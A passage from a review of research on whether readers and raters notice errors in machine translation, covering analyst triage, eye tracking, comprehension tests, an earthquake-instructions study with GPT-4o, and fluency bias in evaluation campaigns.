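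Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, while those with basic French struggled to improve. Incomplete or unnatural English was among the easiest signs of error to learn, along with mistakes caused by similar sounds or noisy recordings. When participants described the system's weaknesses afterwards, they most often mentioned unnatural, literal translation.

The groups were small, and two-thirds of the participants also had a transcript or highlighted errors to help them. The five people with basic French and no such help scored about the same as those with basic French who had it. Everyone received $10 whatever their score, so the stakes were lower than the scoring suggests. The passages were also far worse than a typical app's output, so replacing too many sentences may have been a reasonable response to a system that had already failed several times. In *Should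 I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) also had monolingual English speakers make decisions about translations, but mainly to compare kinds of quality feedback.

### Analysts who do this for a living

People who use machine translation at work may know better than museum visitors when to doubt it. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) tested analysts from a US intelligence agency who had at least three months' experience of sorting foreign texts with machine translation. In this work, analysts who know little or nothing of a language decide which documents a human should translate. A misleading error can waste a translator's time or cause the agency to miss something important.

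For security reasons, the experiment used public comments on Persian news sites instead of intelligence material. The analysts read threads about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. For each comment, they judged whether it was relevant, whom it concerned, and whether it expressed a positive or negative opinion. Two Persian-speaking analysts supplied the correct answers from the original text and graded the translations. They counted a translation as bad if it misstated or omitted important information.

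Martindale and Carpuat tested whether additional translations would help. As a baseline, 12 of the analysts used a single neural system. These 12 correctly identified the target of a comment almost 80% of the time and the opinion 70.5% of the time (67.7% when the translation was bad and 72.5% when it was good).

A gap of 4.8 percentage points is surprisingly small, and with about 360 judgments it could be due to chance. Perhaps the analysts recovered the opinion from the rest of the thread, or the errors often affected something other than the opinion. The comments were also hard to interpret, since the analysts got more than a quarter of opinions wrong even from good translations. Many of those mistakes must have had other causes, such as slang, sarcasm or missing context.

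Across all 26 analysts, including those who saw more than one translation, higher confidence went with about three times the odds of judging relevance correctly. This can be consistent with the museum result, because Xiao and colleagues tested whether confidence varied with the type of translation error, while Martindale and Carpuat tested whether it predicted correct answers. An analyst may feel sure about a comment because it names Hezbollah and is obviously hostile, and unsure about a joke with no names in it. Confidence would then depend on how hard the comment was to judge, and the analyst might still not doubt a fluent error.

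The analysts could also mark an opinion as "unclear", an option the museum visitors did not have when choosing a picture. They were also wary, and fewer than half agreed that they felt safe getting the right information from any single system, whether in the study or at work. Most analysts said the tasks were about as difficult as their usual work or harder, which makes this the most realistic of these experiments, though it involved no real intelligence decisions. Its translation systems also predate the spread of language models.

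### Instructions translated by a language model

Two recent studies have used text from language models. In one, Mao and colleagues compared an easy GPT-4 paraphrase with a more faithful version. Besides rating quality, participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. For simple stories, trust averaged 7.43 with the more faithful version and 6.70 with the easier one. For Marcus Aurelius, the averages did not differ reliably (6.57 and 6.73).

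Readers of the simple stories, then, did not trust the system more for making the text easier. But unlike people who need a translation, they could read the original. The extra trust had no clear effect on what participants were willing to do. Mao and colleagues asked how comfortable they would feel using the system to translate personal information, on subjects from favourite foods to money problems, and found no reliable difference between the two versions.

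Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, tested actual translations that could be dangerous if misunderstood. They had GPT-4o translate an Australian government page on surviving an earthquake into Spanish and Chinese, then cut it to about half its length while keeping the passages that seemed faulty. Native speakers of each language, all translation students or other undergraduates, read the shortened version without the English and answered multiple-choice questions about its instructions.

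The English page warns people not to use a doorway unless they know it is strong enough to bear a load. The Spanish translation used *puerta*, which normally means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood that the sentence was about sheltering under a door frame. Another 27% thought it meant not to go through a doorway, and 19% thought it meant not to open a door. The Chinese version was unclear in a different way, and 66% of its readers understood it correctly.

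Drivers are advised to stop during an earthquake and "proceed cautiously" once it is over. In the Spanish translation, *Continúa con precaución*, 73% of readers took this to mean that they should keep being careful, and only 25% that they should drive on, even though the translation looks fine. Readers can also use context to understand advice despite an error. The Chinese word for "cover" usually refers to covering fire in battle, but 94% understood that they should shelter under something solid.

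Ayvazyan and colleagues had no comparison group that read a good translation, so we can't tell how many of the misunderstandings the translation caused. The English instruction "Do not use a doorway" is not very clear either. A misunderstanding also may not lead to the wrong action. Someone who thinks the warning is about standing at an entrance will probably keep out of the doorway anyway, and the researchers saw little danger in drivers staying where they had stopped. Six months later, GPT-4o no longer made some of the errors.

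After the students received the English text and learned that ChatGPT had produced the translation, the researchers asked them to correct it. Only 13% of the Spanish speakers changed *puerta*, although the English word was "doorway". ChatGPT then revised its translation, replacing *puerta* with *marco de puerta* ("door frame"). Of the students who had kept the original wording, 30% considered this improvement unjustified.

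The Chinese speakers rated a weaker revision more favorably. ChatGPT's revision of the doorway instruction was still ambiguous and could mean "don't stand in the doorway" or "don't stand at the door". Even so, 44% rated it better than their own version, and only 5% called it misleading or wrong. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its natural wording hid the imprecision.

That is plausible, but the two groups also began with different opinions of ChatGPT. The Chinese speakers tended to expect it to revise translations better than they could, while the Spanish speakers tended to expect it to do worse. The Chinese speakers may have approved of the new sentence because it read well or because they already thought highly of ChatGPT. Telling half of each group that a professional translator had written the revisions would help separate the two explanations.

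## Eye tracking and comprehension tests

Asking people whether a translation seems right can make them more suspicious of it than they would otherwise be. An eye tracker avoids this by recording where on a screen they look, which shows where they slow down or reread. Readers who slow down at errors of meaning that still fit the sentence have noticed a problem, at least unconsciously, while readers who slow down only at errors that break the sentence will miss a fluent mistranslation.

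### What eye movements measure

A reader's eyes rest on a word for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, then jump seven to nine letters in about 30 milliseconds, taking in almost nothing during the jump. The pauses are called *fixations*, the jumps *saccades*, and backward jumps *regressions*. Colman, Fonteyne and colleagues explain in *GECO-MT* (2022) that harder text usually brings longer fixations, shorter saccades and more regressions.

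Researchers add up fixations in several ways. Suppose someone reads "Take the tablets with milk before breakfast". They look at "tablets" for 210 milliseconds, then "milk" for 230, go back to "tablets" for 180, return to "milk" for 150, and move on to "breakfast".

| Measure for "milk" | What it includes | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration | Fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 230 |
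| Total reading time | All fixations on the word | 230 + 150 = 380 |
| Go-past time | All fixations from the first one on the word until the eyes move beyond it | 230 + 180 + 150 = 560 |

A long gaze duration tends to mean that the word itself was hard to process, while a long go-past time tends to mean that the word was hard to fit into the sentence.

All these measures reflect effort, which does not necessarily indicate doubt. The reader who went back to "tablets" may have found the advice strange, or may have wanted to memorise it. Someone may look for a long time at "Do not take the tablets with a newt" and disbelieve it, then look for just as long at the name of an unfamiliar drug and believe it.

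### Slower reading of poor translations

As far as Doherty, O'Brien and Carl knew, their *Eye Tracking as an Automatic MT Evaluation Technique* (2010) was the first study to try eye tracking on machine translation. Ten native French speakers, all students at Dublin City University, read 50 sentences from antivirus software documentation that a rule-based system had translated from English. In an earlier study, four evaluators had rated 25 of these sentences among the best in a larger collection and the other 25 among the worst.

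The students looked at the bad sentences for an average of 7.4 seconds, 45% longer than the 5.1 seconds they spent on the good ones. They also made more fixations on the bad sentences, but the average length of a fixation hardly differed. Neither did pupil size, which some researchers use as another sign of mental effort. The correlation between gaze time and quality was moderate (−0.46), and 8 of the 23 sentences with above-average gaze time per character were good. The three slowest readers all had a strong background in languages or translation and seemed to pay more attention to grammar and spelling.

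This experiment couldn't show whether accuracy matters to readers. The students saw only the French, and Doherty and colleagues say they did not consider adequacy. The evaluators had graded the sentences from "excellent" to "poor", so a poor one could be clumsy, wrong or both.

Later studies looked at particular errors within a text. In a 2012 experiment that Colman and colleagues summarise, Stymne and colleagues found no overall difference in eye movements between human and machine translations, but readers made more fixations and looked longer where the machine had made an error. Word order errors, which anyone who knows the language can see, held their gaze longest, followed by incorrect or missing words.

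A Lithuanian group has run two such experiments. In the first, in 2020, fourteen people read a 179-word news item about vaccines that Google Translate had translated into Lithuanian. They looked 24% longer at the segments with errors than at the others, and made 23% more fixations on them. They spent the most time, 82% more than the average for correct segments, on a segment with a word printed twice, the same kind of error as "clinical clinical trials".

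Two of the errors changed the meaning in an important way. "Other childhood vaccines" became "vaccines of other children". A statement that the vaccine neither increases the risk of autism nor triggers it became "vaccine does not increase the risk of autism, or triggers autism". Readers looked at the segment with the faulty negation for 51% longer than at an average correct one. "Vaccines of other children" was one of four segments with wrong case endings, and readers looked at each of these for 42% to 60% longer than average.

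So readers may have slowed down at some errors of meaning. But both errors are visibly odd in Lithuanian, since the autism sentence contradicts itself and "vaccines of other children" is puzzling unless the article has been discussing somebody's children. Each is also only one phrase, and the segments varied from 11 to 40 characters, so the longer ones would have taken more time anyway.

For the second experiment, in *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?*, Kasperė and colleagues (2023) chose 12 stretches of text with errors and 12 without from a recipe of 371 words translated by Google Translate. To keep the length constant, they chose stretches of 18 to 20 characters. Eleven translators and editors and 19 people from other occupations read the recipe, knowing that a machine had translated it. The table shows the average share of reading time that each group spent on these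 stretches.

| Readers | 12 stretches with errors | 12 stretches without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translators and editors | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Others | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The difference is much smaller than in the earlier studies, about 7% for the professionals and 12% for the others. The comparison combines mistranslations, omissions, additions and wrong word endings, so a few glaring errors could account for the whole difference.

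Eye tracking can also fail to detect large differences in quality. *Eye tracking measures as indicators of readability for machine-translated texts*, a study of English–Slovene translation, compared raw output with partly and fully corrected versions. Eye movements did not differ between people who read the raw version and people who read the partly corrected one.

### A novel and a short story

For their corpus GECO-MT, Colman and colleagues at Ghent University recorded the eye movements of twenty Dutch-speaking students reading the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Each student attended four sessions of about two and a half hours, alternating between a published Dutch translation and one that Google Translate produced in May 2019. *EMTeC* (2024) describes a collection of eye movements on machine-generated texts, the only one its developers knew of in August 2024.

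An annotator had already marked every error in Google's version, and more than half of its sentences had at least one. Even so, the students took only slightly longer to read it, averaging 21.7 seconds per paragraph against 20.8 for the human translation. Because the human translation was a little wordier, the difference per word was larger, at about 7.5%.

The students spent most of the extra time rereading. Their first fixation on a word was only 1.5% longer in the machine translation (218 milliseconds against 215), but go-past time was 6.7% longer (294 against 275). They seem to have recognised the words easily and then had some trouble making sense of them together. These are simple averages, which Colman and colleagues chose not to test for significance because a proper analysis has to account for the word, the reader and the position in the story.

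Colman and colleagues' conference slides show some results from an analysis of that kind. The machine translation slowed the students mainly early in the experiment. Perhaps they later got used to its style, or knew the characters well enough to guess what a strange sentence meant. They may also have stopped trying to work out every oddity. Students with better language skills read the human translation faster than the others did, but not the machine translation.

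The corpus could help answer the question about errors of meaning, because the annotator classified each error as one of accuracy or fluency. Colman and colleagues point out that, in principle, only fluency errors can affect the eye movements of someone who can't see the source. In practice, a wrong meaning often makes the text odd as well. "We had a good yarn about old times" came out in Dutch as having "a good ball of wool about old times", which would make most readers pause. "Come and be refreshed!", an offer of tea, came out as "Come and be renewed!", which is odd in that context but still makes sense.

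A direct test would compare accuracy errors that also make the Dutch less fluent with those that don't. Colman and colleagues planned to study the effects of different types of error and made their data freely available, but no analysis by error type appears to have been published.

Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), in *To MT or not to MT*, found no effect of errors on fixation time. Eight Dutch speakers read Kurt Vonnegut's story "2BR02B" in one of four versions, with two readers for each: the English original, a human translation, a machine translation, and a machine translation that professionals had corrected. Reviewers had counted 75 errors in the human translation, 221 in the corrected machine translation and 528 in the uncorrected one. Total fixation time averaged 239 milliseconds per word in segments with errors and 237 in segments without (p = 0.87).

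Interviews immediately after the reading suggest why. Both readers of the machine translation said that much of it made no sense, and one was "completely confused" by a passage. They laughed at some phrases, tried to work out what the words should have been, and eventually gave up and skimmed. Skimming shortens fixation times, so it could have offset the time they spent puzzling over errors earlier. With only two readers for each version, ordinary differences in reading speed could also hide an effect.

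Difficult, inventive writing held readers' attention. Translators had identified 185 places in the English text, such as wordplay and invented terms, that called for a creative solution. Readers spent longer on these places, especially in the human translation, and praised some of the solutions in interviews. Average fixation time per word was 297 milliseconds for the human translation and 219 for the machine translation. Treating longer gaze time as a sign of poor quality would have wrongly ranked the machine translation above the human one.

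A cheaper method measures reading time without a camera, by having readers press a key to reveal each sentence. *Machine Translation for Open Scholarly Communication* (2024) used this method with 32 staff members at Ghent University, who read academic texts on a screen. The texts came from three fields, and each had one human translation and three machine translations. A linguist scored the quality of the machine translations by comparing them with the source.

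In social science and neuroscience, people read a translation faster when it had a better score and more slowly when it had more critical errors. In climate science, quality made no measurable difference, perhaps because readers in a language department found these texts hard whoever had translated them. The slower reading in the first two fields could be a reaction to awkward sentences rather than to inaccuracy. The linguist marked both errors of meaning and clumsy language, but the scores and times are for whole texts of 120 to 200 words, and a translation with several critical errors of meaning will usually have awkward sentences too.

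### Errors that readers fail to notice

A recent experiment on ordinary English gives a better idea of what happens when readers miss an error. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, had 77 students read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication." The verb should be "is", but the plural "magazines" just before it makes the mistake easy to overlook. After the sentence disappeared, the students had to say whether anything was wrong with it. Most of the other sentences were followed by ordinary comprehension questions, so the students had no reason to proofread.

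Readers noticed only 21.7% of the errors and objected to 8.5% of the correct sentences. They spent about three-quarters of a second longer on a sentence when they noticed an error than when they missed one. When they missed it, they spent no longer than on a correct sentence. Reading slowed by about 20 milliseconds around the verb, but Staub and colleagues found that this delay was no larger than they would expect from "are" being a less predictable word there.

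So readers can miss an error in plain view, and their eye movements then show almost no sign of it. A fluent mistranslation is even harder to notice, because nothing in the English is wrong. It may not even cause the small delay that an unpredictable word does. People spend less time on predictable words, so they would probably read the earlier mistranslation of "whey" as "alcohol" faster than the accurate sentence.

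This is an inference from research on grammar, not translation. To test it, researchers would need to compare accurate and inaccurate translations that read equally well, and no eye-tracking study appears to have done this. The evidence so far is consistent with the simplest answer, that readers slow down at an error of meaning only when it makes the text odd.

Readers' expectations also affect what they notice. In a second experiment with 69 students, Staub and colleagues added some obvious mistakes, such as "the ships was used for commercial transport". This time, the students caught 35.5% of the subtle errors. When 28 students from the first experiment were shown a sentence with one of the subtle errors and asked to judge its grammar, 20 identified the mistake. Annotators who mark up a translation are in a similar position to these 28 students. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*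 had readers underline mistakes in everyday texts and also found that some kinds attract much more attention than others.

These results suggest that a clumsy translation might make readers more cautious. Someone who has just seen "a good ball of wool about old times" may read the next page more critically, though this would help them catch only errors that are visible in the text.

### Gaze as evidence of trust

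The two Lithuanian experiments got conflicting results on whether readers who looked longer at the errors had a lower opinion of the translation, as would be expected if slow reading were a sign of distrust. In the 2020 experiment, readers who spent more time on the errors were *more* satisfied with the text (r = 0.64), although the p-value of 0.045 implies that the calculation included only ten readers. Their ratings of its quality and usability had no clear relationship with gaze.

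In 2023 Kasperė and colleagues had readers rate the recipe for quality, usability and satisfaction, each on a scale from 3 to 15. Both groups' average ratings were low. Translators and editors gave it 5.4 for quality, 6.0 for usability and 3.5 for satisfaction, while the other readers gave it 6.3, 6.7 and 5.8. The gap in satisfaction is the largest, but its statistical significance is uncertain because the article reports both p < 0.001 and p = 0.157 for what seems to be the same comparison.

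This time the less satisfied readers outside the profession spent longer on the errors, 12.0% of their reading time against 10.6% for the more satisfied ones. This may reflect distrust, but readers who gave the text a low score for quality also spent longer on the passages without errors (10.7% against 9.4%), so they may just have been more careful readers. The pattern was reversed among the professionals. Those who found the recipe more usable spent 14.3% of their time on the errors, against 12.4% for those who found it less usable.

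A short look is also hard to interpret. A reader may pass quickly over a sentence because it seems fine or, like the Vonnegut readers, because they have given up on the translation. An eye tracker would record much the same thing in both cases, even though only the first reader trusts the text.

Researchers who want to study trust therefore have to ask about it or observe a decision, as in the museum experiment where visitors chose a picture. Eye tracking could still help. Staub and colleagues learned a good deal by asking one question after each sentence and grouping the eye movements by answer. A translation study could do the same with the question "Do you think this is what the original says?" to find out whether people who believe a wrong sentence hesitated over it first.

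### What readers understood and what they thought they understood

Comprehension tests check what people took from the text. Studies of fiction have mostly found that readers of machine translations answer questions about as well as other readers but feel that they have understood less. The worrying result would be readers who are confident that they have understood but are wrong.

The students who read the Agatha Christie novel answered multiple-choice questions on the plot after each chapter. They got 82.0% right when they read the machine translation and 85.7% when they read the human one. Colman and colleagues conclude that objective comprehension did not differ. But with twenty readers, the true difference could plausibly range from about 10 points in favour of the human translation to 2 or 3 points in favour of the machine translation.

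The students also read summaries of the chapters and estimated how well these matched what they had read. Their average estimate was 81.1% after the machine translation and 86.5% after the human one, a statistically significant difference. Colman and colleagues treat these estimates as a measure of subjective comprehension.

Of the eight Vonnegut readers, the two who read the machine translation scored highest on the comprehension test, averaging 9.5 out of 10, compared with 9 for the English original, 8.5 for the human translation and 6.5 for the corrected machine translation. Yet they were also the ones who complained that they could not follow the story. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas suggest that these readers understood the basic events and used the context to fill in the rest.

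That experiment was a small follow-up to *To be or not to be* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2024), in which 103 Catalan speakers and 120 Dutch speakers read a randomly assigned version of the same story online. Professional reviewers had unanimously called the machine translations extremely poor, but the people who read them averaged 7.8 out of 10 on the comprehension questions, compared with 8.2 for the human translations and 8.3 for the English original, which only Dutch speakers read. Across both languages, these differences were not significant.

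But the test may have understated the harm. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used it to exclude people who were not reading seriously, so anyone with fewer than five correct answers could not continue. If the machine translation had confused some readers so badly that they failed, their scores would be missing from the average.

Among the readers who continued, Catalan speakers with the machine translation found the story harder to make sense of than those with the human translation did. Dutch speakers with the machine translation found it harder than those who read it in English, but not significantly harder than those with the human translation. How sorry readers felt for the characters did not depend on the version. The same researchers' 2020 study, in which 88 Catalan readers read a different story, also found that machine translation harmed understanding of the narrative more than any other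 part of the reading experience.

Readers could see that these translations of fiction were bad. They thought they had understood the text poorly, which was a sensible reaction to hundreds of visible errors. Their reaction is weak evidence of what would happen with a translation that reads well throughout.

The academic texts come closer to the worrying case, in which readers trust a fluent but inaccurate translation. After each text, the Ghent readers answered a multiple-choice question about the content and said whether the translation was good enough to get the gist.

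| Field | Wrong answers | Translation judged usable for gist |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 11% | 81% |
| Neuroscience | 25% | 81% |
| Climate science | 52% | 67% |

In climate science, readers gave more wrong answers than right ones but considered two-thirds of the translations usable. The percentages for wrong answers and usable translations add up to 119, so in at least 19% of cases the same reader answered wrongly and judged the translation usable. However, a reader can miss one question and still have a fair idea of the text.

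The figures also include the human translations, and in climate science the ratings differed little between versions. People may simply overestimate how well they understand difficult science. In neuroscience, readers did react to the weakest of the three systems, judging its output usable only 65% of the time. In social science, they rated translations by DeepL, a commercial system, slightly above the human ones (89% against 83%), but with 48 readings of each kind, the gap is about three readings.

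Misplaced confidence in a translation is more dangerous in an emergency, when it could get the reader hurt. In 2020, Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell asked 61 people to read crisis messages in English and Italian and rate how comprehensible and trustworthy they were. According to a summary by Kasperė and colleagues, ratings for raw machine translations did not differ significantly from those for corrected ones, and people with weaker English were more positive about the raw versions.

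That might mean the raw translations were good, or that readers could not see the errors in them. Comprehensibility ratings cannot distinguish the two, because a clearly written message can still give the wrong instruction.

### Right answers from wrong translations

The same problem affects tests with right and wrong answers. Suppose people read "Take the tablets with milk" and then answer the question "Can you take these tablets with milk?" The correct answer is "yes" according to the English translation but "no" according to the German leaflet. A test that uses the translation as its answer key measures how well people understood the translation rather than the source, so it gives full marks to everyone who was misled.

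Marking each answer against both texts avoids this.

| Answer | Agrees with the translation | Agrees with the source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The reader understood the translation and it misled them |
| No | No | Yes | The reader misread it, guessed, or already knew about the medicine |
| I can't tell | No | No | The reader doubted the translation or did not take it in |

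The right answer key depends on the test's purpose. Martindale and Carpuat used the misleading translation as the key in their pilot study because they wanted readers who had absorbed the error. Ayvazyan and colleagues wanted to know whether people would be safe, so they used the source text as the key for the earthquake advice.

Even when answers are marked against the source text, a test can miss serious errors if few of its questions concern them. A test on the leaflet might have ten questions, only one of them about milk. If the milk instruction is the translation's only error, readers who understand the translation perfectly will all score 90%. That looks like a slight loss of information, but they would all take the tablets with milk. Questions about the plot of a novel have the same weakness, since a mistranslated sentence rarely changes the main events.

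Kasperė and colleagues dealt with this by basing all four of their questions on errors in the recipe. Their results are hard to use because they report that the translators and editors understood the text better than the other readers, but give medians of 2 correct answers for the professionals and 3 for the others.

The scoring problem also makes the results for the Agatha Christie summaries ambiguous. Students who read the machine translation thought the summaries matched the text less well. They may have felt unsure of what they had read, or they may have understood the Dutch quite well and correctly noticed that it told a slightly different story from the summary. In the second case, the lower figure would indicate mistranslation rather than poor comprehension.

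Readers get some answers wrong for reasons unrelated to the translation, so researchers also need to test people on a good translation for comparison. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (2018) points to a set of test results that includes both. The results cover 36 documents, each in a human translation and in machine translations by Google, Bing, Moses and Systran. Researchers could also have another group answer the questions without reading anything, to measure how many people can answer from general knowledge.

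To identify readers who are confident in their wrong answers, researchers also need a confidence rating for each answer. The studies of fiction instead asked about a whole chapter or story. A reader confused by fifty sentences and misled by one would truthfully report that the text was hard to follow, but might still have no doubts about the sentence that misled them.

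## Whether people who rate translations reward fluency over accuracy

Developers use people's ratings to compare translation systems and sometimes to train new ones. If good English makes raters overlook errors, as it does with many readers, systems that make fluent errors will score too well. But raters can spot errors more easily than a patient reading a translated leaflet, because they usually see either the source text or a correct translation.

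### Direct assessment and error annotation

In *direct assessment*, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues described the method in 2017 and tried it on Spanish and English translations from the 2012 WMT campaign. Raters recruited online saw one translation at a time and moved an unnumbered slider to show how much they agreed with a statement. For fluency, the statement was "The text is fluent English", and raters saw only the translation. For adequacy, they compared the translation with a human one, as in the ARPA evaluations.

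Some people give high scores to everything, and others use only the middle of the scale. To correct for this, the method standardises each score:

z = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

If a harsh rater's scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and a generous rater's average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, then a 60 from the first and an 80 from the second both standardise to 1. A system's result is the average of its standardised scores.

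Online workers can earn money faster by clicking at random, so Graham and colleagues included damaged copies of some translations and discarded the work of anyone who did not reliably score the copies lower than the originals. Only 94 of the 319 people who rated the adequacy of English translations passed. The researchers damaged a translation by deleting a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of nine to fifteen. That usually makes the English less fluent too, so a worker who judged only fluency might have passed.

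In *expert error annotation*, professional translators mark and classify each error instead of giving an overall score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, applied a version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework to translations from WMT 2020. Errors add points, so a lower score is better. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except for minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. A segment too garbled to mark up gets 25, the maximum.

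Under these rules, a major mistranslation carries the same penalty as a major grammatical error, so accuracy counts for more only if translators judge accuracy errors to be more serious. They did so in both language pairs. For English–German, they graded 24.2% of accuracy errors as major, but only 1.8% of fluency errors. For Chinese–English, the figures were 69.3% and 10.5%. Accuracy errors made up 62% of the machine systems' penalty points for English–German and 70% for Chinese–English, while fluency errors made up 13% and 11%. Experts who can see the source therefore do not seem to value fluency above accuracy.

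### Why fluency and adequacy scores rise and fall together

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reported on a WMT campaign in which raters scored translations from one to five for both adequacy and fluency. The researchers ranked the systems on each scale for 12 combinations of languages and texts, with five to eight systems in each, and found correlations between the two rankings of 0.71 to 1.00. They wrote that people seem to have a hard time separating the two qualities and that the distinction "might be false". According to Graham and colleagues, other researchers took this result as a reason to combine the two into a single scale.

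One explanation is that better systems produce translations that are both more accurate and better written. Another is that good writing leads people to give higher scores for accuracy. Let A be a translation's true adequacy and F its fluency, and suppose raters' adequacy scores are R = A + bF, where b is the influence of fluency. Then

cov(R, F) = cov(A, F) + b var(F)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. Ratings alone give R and F but not A. A strong relationship between the scores could therefore come from the first term on the right, the second, or both.

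An experiment could separate the effects of fluency and accuracy by changing a translation's fluency while keeping its meaning the same. Raters who know German might score "Do not take the tablets with milk" and "The tablets not with milk to take" for adequacy. Both keep the warning, so if raters consistently scored the clumsy version lower, the difference would be due to fluency.

Graham and colleagues ruled out one simple cause of the correlation between fluency and adequacy scores. The raters in 2007 scored both qualities together, so one answer could have influenced the other. Graham and colleagues collected the two kinds of score in separate sessions, but the systems' average scores still correlated at 0.98 for translation into English and 0.89 for translation into Spanish. There were exceptions, such as a Spanish–English system that scored higher than another for fluency but significantly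 lower for adequacy. Fluency may still have influenced the adequacy scores, because people who rate adequacy have to read the translation.

Adequacy and fluency rankings agree less closely when they are based on expert error annotation. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split the errors that experts marked at WMT in 2023 and 2024 into adequacy and fluency errors and ranked the systems by each. The two rankings differed on 26% to 33% of system pairs, compared with about 10% in Graham and colleagues' scores.

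We would expect this if a general impression influences slider scores and having to point to each error reduces that influence. But one of the 2012 systems was far worse than the rest, while the 2023 and 2024 systems were probably closer in quality, and the order of two similar systems is easier to reverse. Annotators also put each error in a single category, so an error that counts against accuracy does not count against fluency.

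*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) describes an experiment closer to the ideal one. The researchers had one English–French system produce both ordinary output and output meant to resemble text originally written in French. Raters scored the second version higher for fluency, and also for adequacy when they compared it with the English source. Its more natural wording may have made them more generous about accuracy, but the two versions were different translations, so the second may really have been more accurate.

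People can separate accuracy from fluency to some extent. Carroll's Russian-speaking raters judged a garbled translation to be fairly faithful. In Popović's Croatian and Serbian reviews, annotators agreed more about errors of meaning than about comprehension problems (0.61 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests they weren't judging meaning mainly by how well the text read.

### Crowd workers and professionals

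People without training in translation tend to rate machine translations more leniently than professional translators do. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites a 2017 comparison by Castilho and colleagues in which crowd workers gave higher scores than professionals in all 11 languages tested and made very few corrections. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) repeats Castilho and colleagues' explanation that non-translators may miss subtle differences. But the crowd workers scored both fluency and adequacy higher, so this result does not show that they valued fluency more.

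These raters' leniency matters because they have greatly influenced the field. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the judgments at WMT 2019, and machine translation researchers the rest.

Freitag and colleagues compared the official WMT 2020 rankings with rankings based on expert error annotation. Crowd workers produced the official Chinese–English ranking by comparing translations with a human reference, and a mix of researchers and translators produced the English–German one. The official English–German ranking had little in common with the experts' ranking, and the Chinese–English one tended to be the reverse of theirs.

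If fluent writing had swayed the official raters, their rankings should be higher for systems in which the experts found fewer fluency errors. This table gives the rank correlation, based on the published scores, between the official ranking of the machine systems and the experts' rankings by fewest errors.

| | Systems | Correlation with accuracy ranking | Correlation with fluency ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
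| English–German | 7 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Chinese–English | 8 | 0.55 | −0.26 |

In both cases, the official ranking was closer to the accuracy ranking than to the fluency ranking. eTranslation, the English–German system with the fewest penalty points for fluency, came last among the machine systems in the official ranking. These correlations are rough because there were so few systems and some differed only slightly in fluency. But they give no sign that the campaign's raters rewarded fluency over accuracy.

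The largest disagreements were about human translations. The official Chinese–English ranking put a professional translation below all eight machine systems, while the experts put it above all of them. For English–German, linguists had produced one of the human versions by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. It came last of ten in the official ranking and third in the experts'. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. This differs from a preference for fluency, which would lead them to mark down clumsy but accurate translations rather than good free ones.

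Professional translators may share some of this preference. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested a Chinese–English system whose developers had reported that it matched professional translators. Four professionals compared its translations of news articles with human ones, checked both against the Chinese, and judged which expressed the meaning better. Another four saw only the translations and judged which was better English. The table shows how often each group chose the human translation, excluding ties.

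| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, with the Chinese source | 46% | 58% |
| English, without the source | 62% | 69% |

In Läubli and colleagues' study, raters who judged fluency without seeing the source preferred the human translation more strongly than raters who saw it. The researchers had expected the machine to do better on fluency, then considered the main strength of neural translation. The machine's English may have been worse than they expected. They also suggest that the raters who saw the source, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more favourable to the machine's literal style.

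Reading whole articles made errors easier to find. In a report about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine system used three names, one of which mentioned Twitter. Each name might look acceptable to someone reading only one sentence. The system translated every sentence separately, so the result may not apply to language models that translate whole articles at once.

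### Which errors cost the most

Kirchhoff and colleagues found in 2013 that people disliked word-order errors most, and readers can see these without the source text. This seems to be evidence that people prefer fluency, but the experiment used partly artificial translations, and the researchers had to set the severity of each error themselves.

A 2014 experiment used real translations from English into Chinese, Arabic and Russian. For each language, three professional translators scored the output from one to five, and a fourth marked the errors. A statistical model then estimated how much each type of error lowered the scores. The most frequent errors did not always lower scores the most. Missing words had the largest effect in Chinese and Russian, and wrong or extra words had the largest effect in Arabic. Roughly a tenfold increase in the percentage of missing words lowered the score by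 1.76 points in Chinese and 1.30 in Russian. The same increase in word order errors lowered it by 1.01 and 0.18 points, respectively.

These results suggest that experts don't generally prefer fluency, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Missing words can make a sentence read badly as well as remove information, and in Van Brussel and colleagues' study, most of the statistical system's omissions were noticeable from the Dutch alone. If the omissions in 2014 were similar, the translators may have lowered their scores partly because the gaps made the sentences read badly.

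### Readers of translated novels

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The system drafted, reviewed and revised each translation in several rounds. Each participant read two versions of roughly the first 8,000 words of two novels, without knowing which version was which. A day or more later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words.

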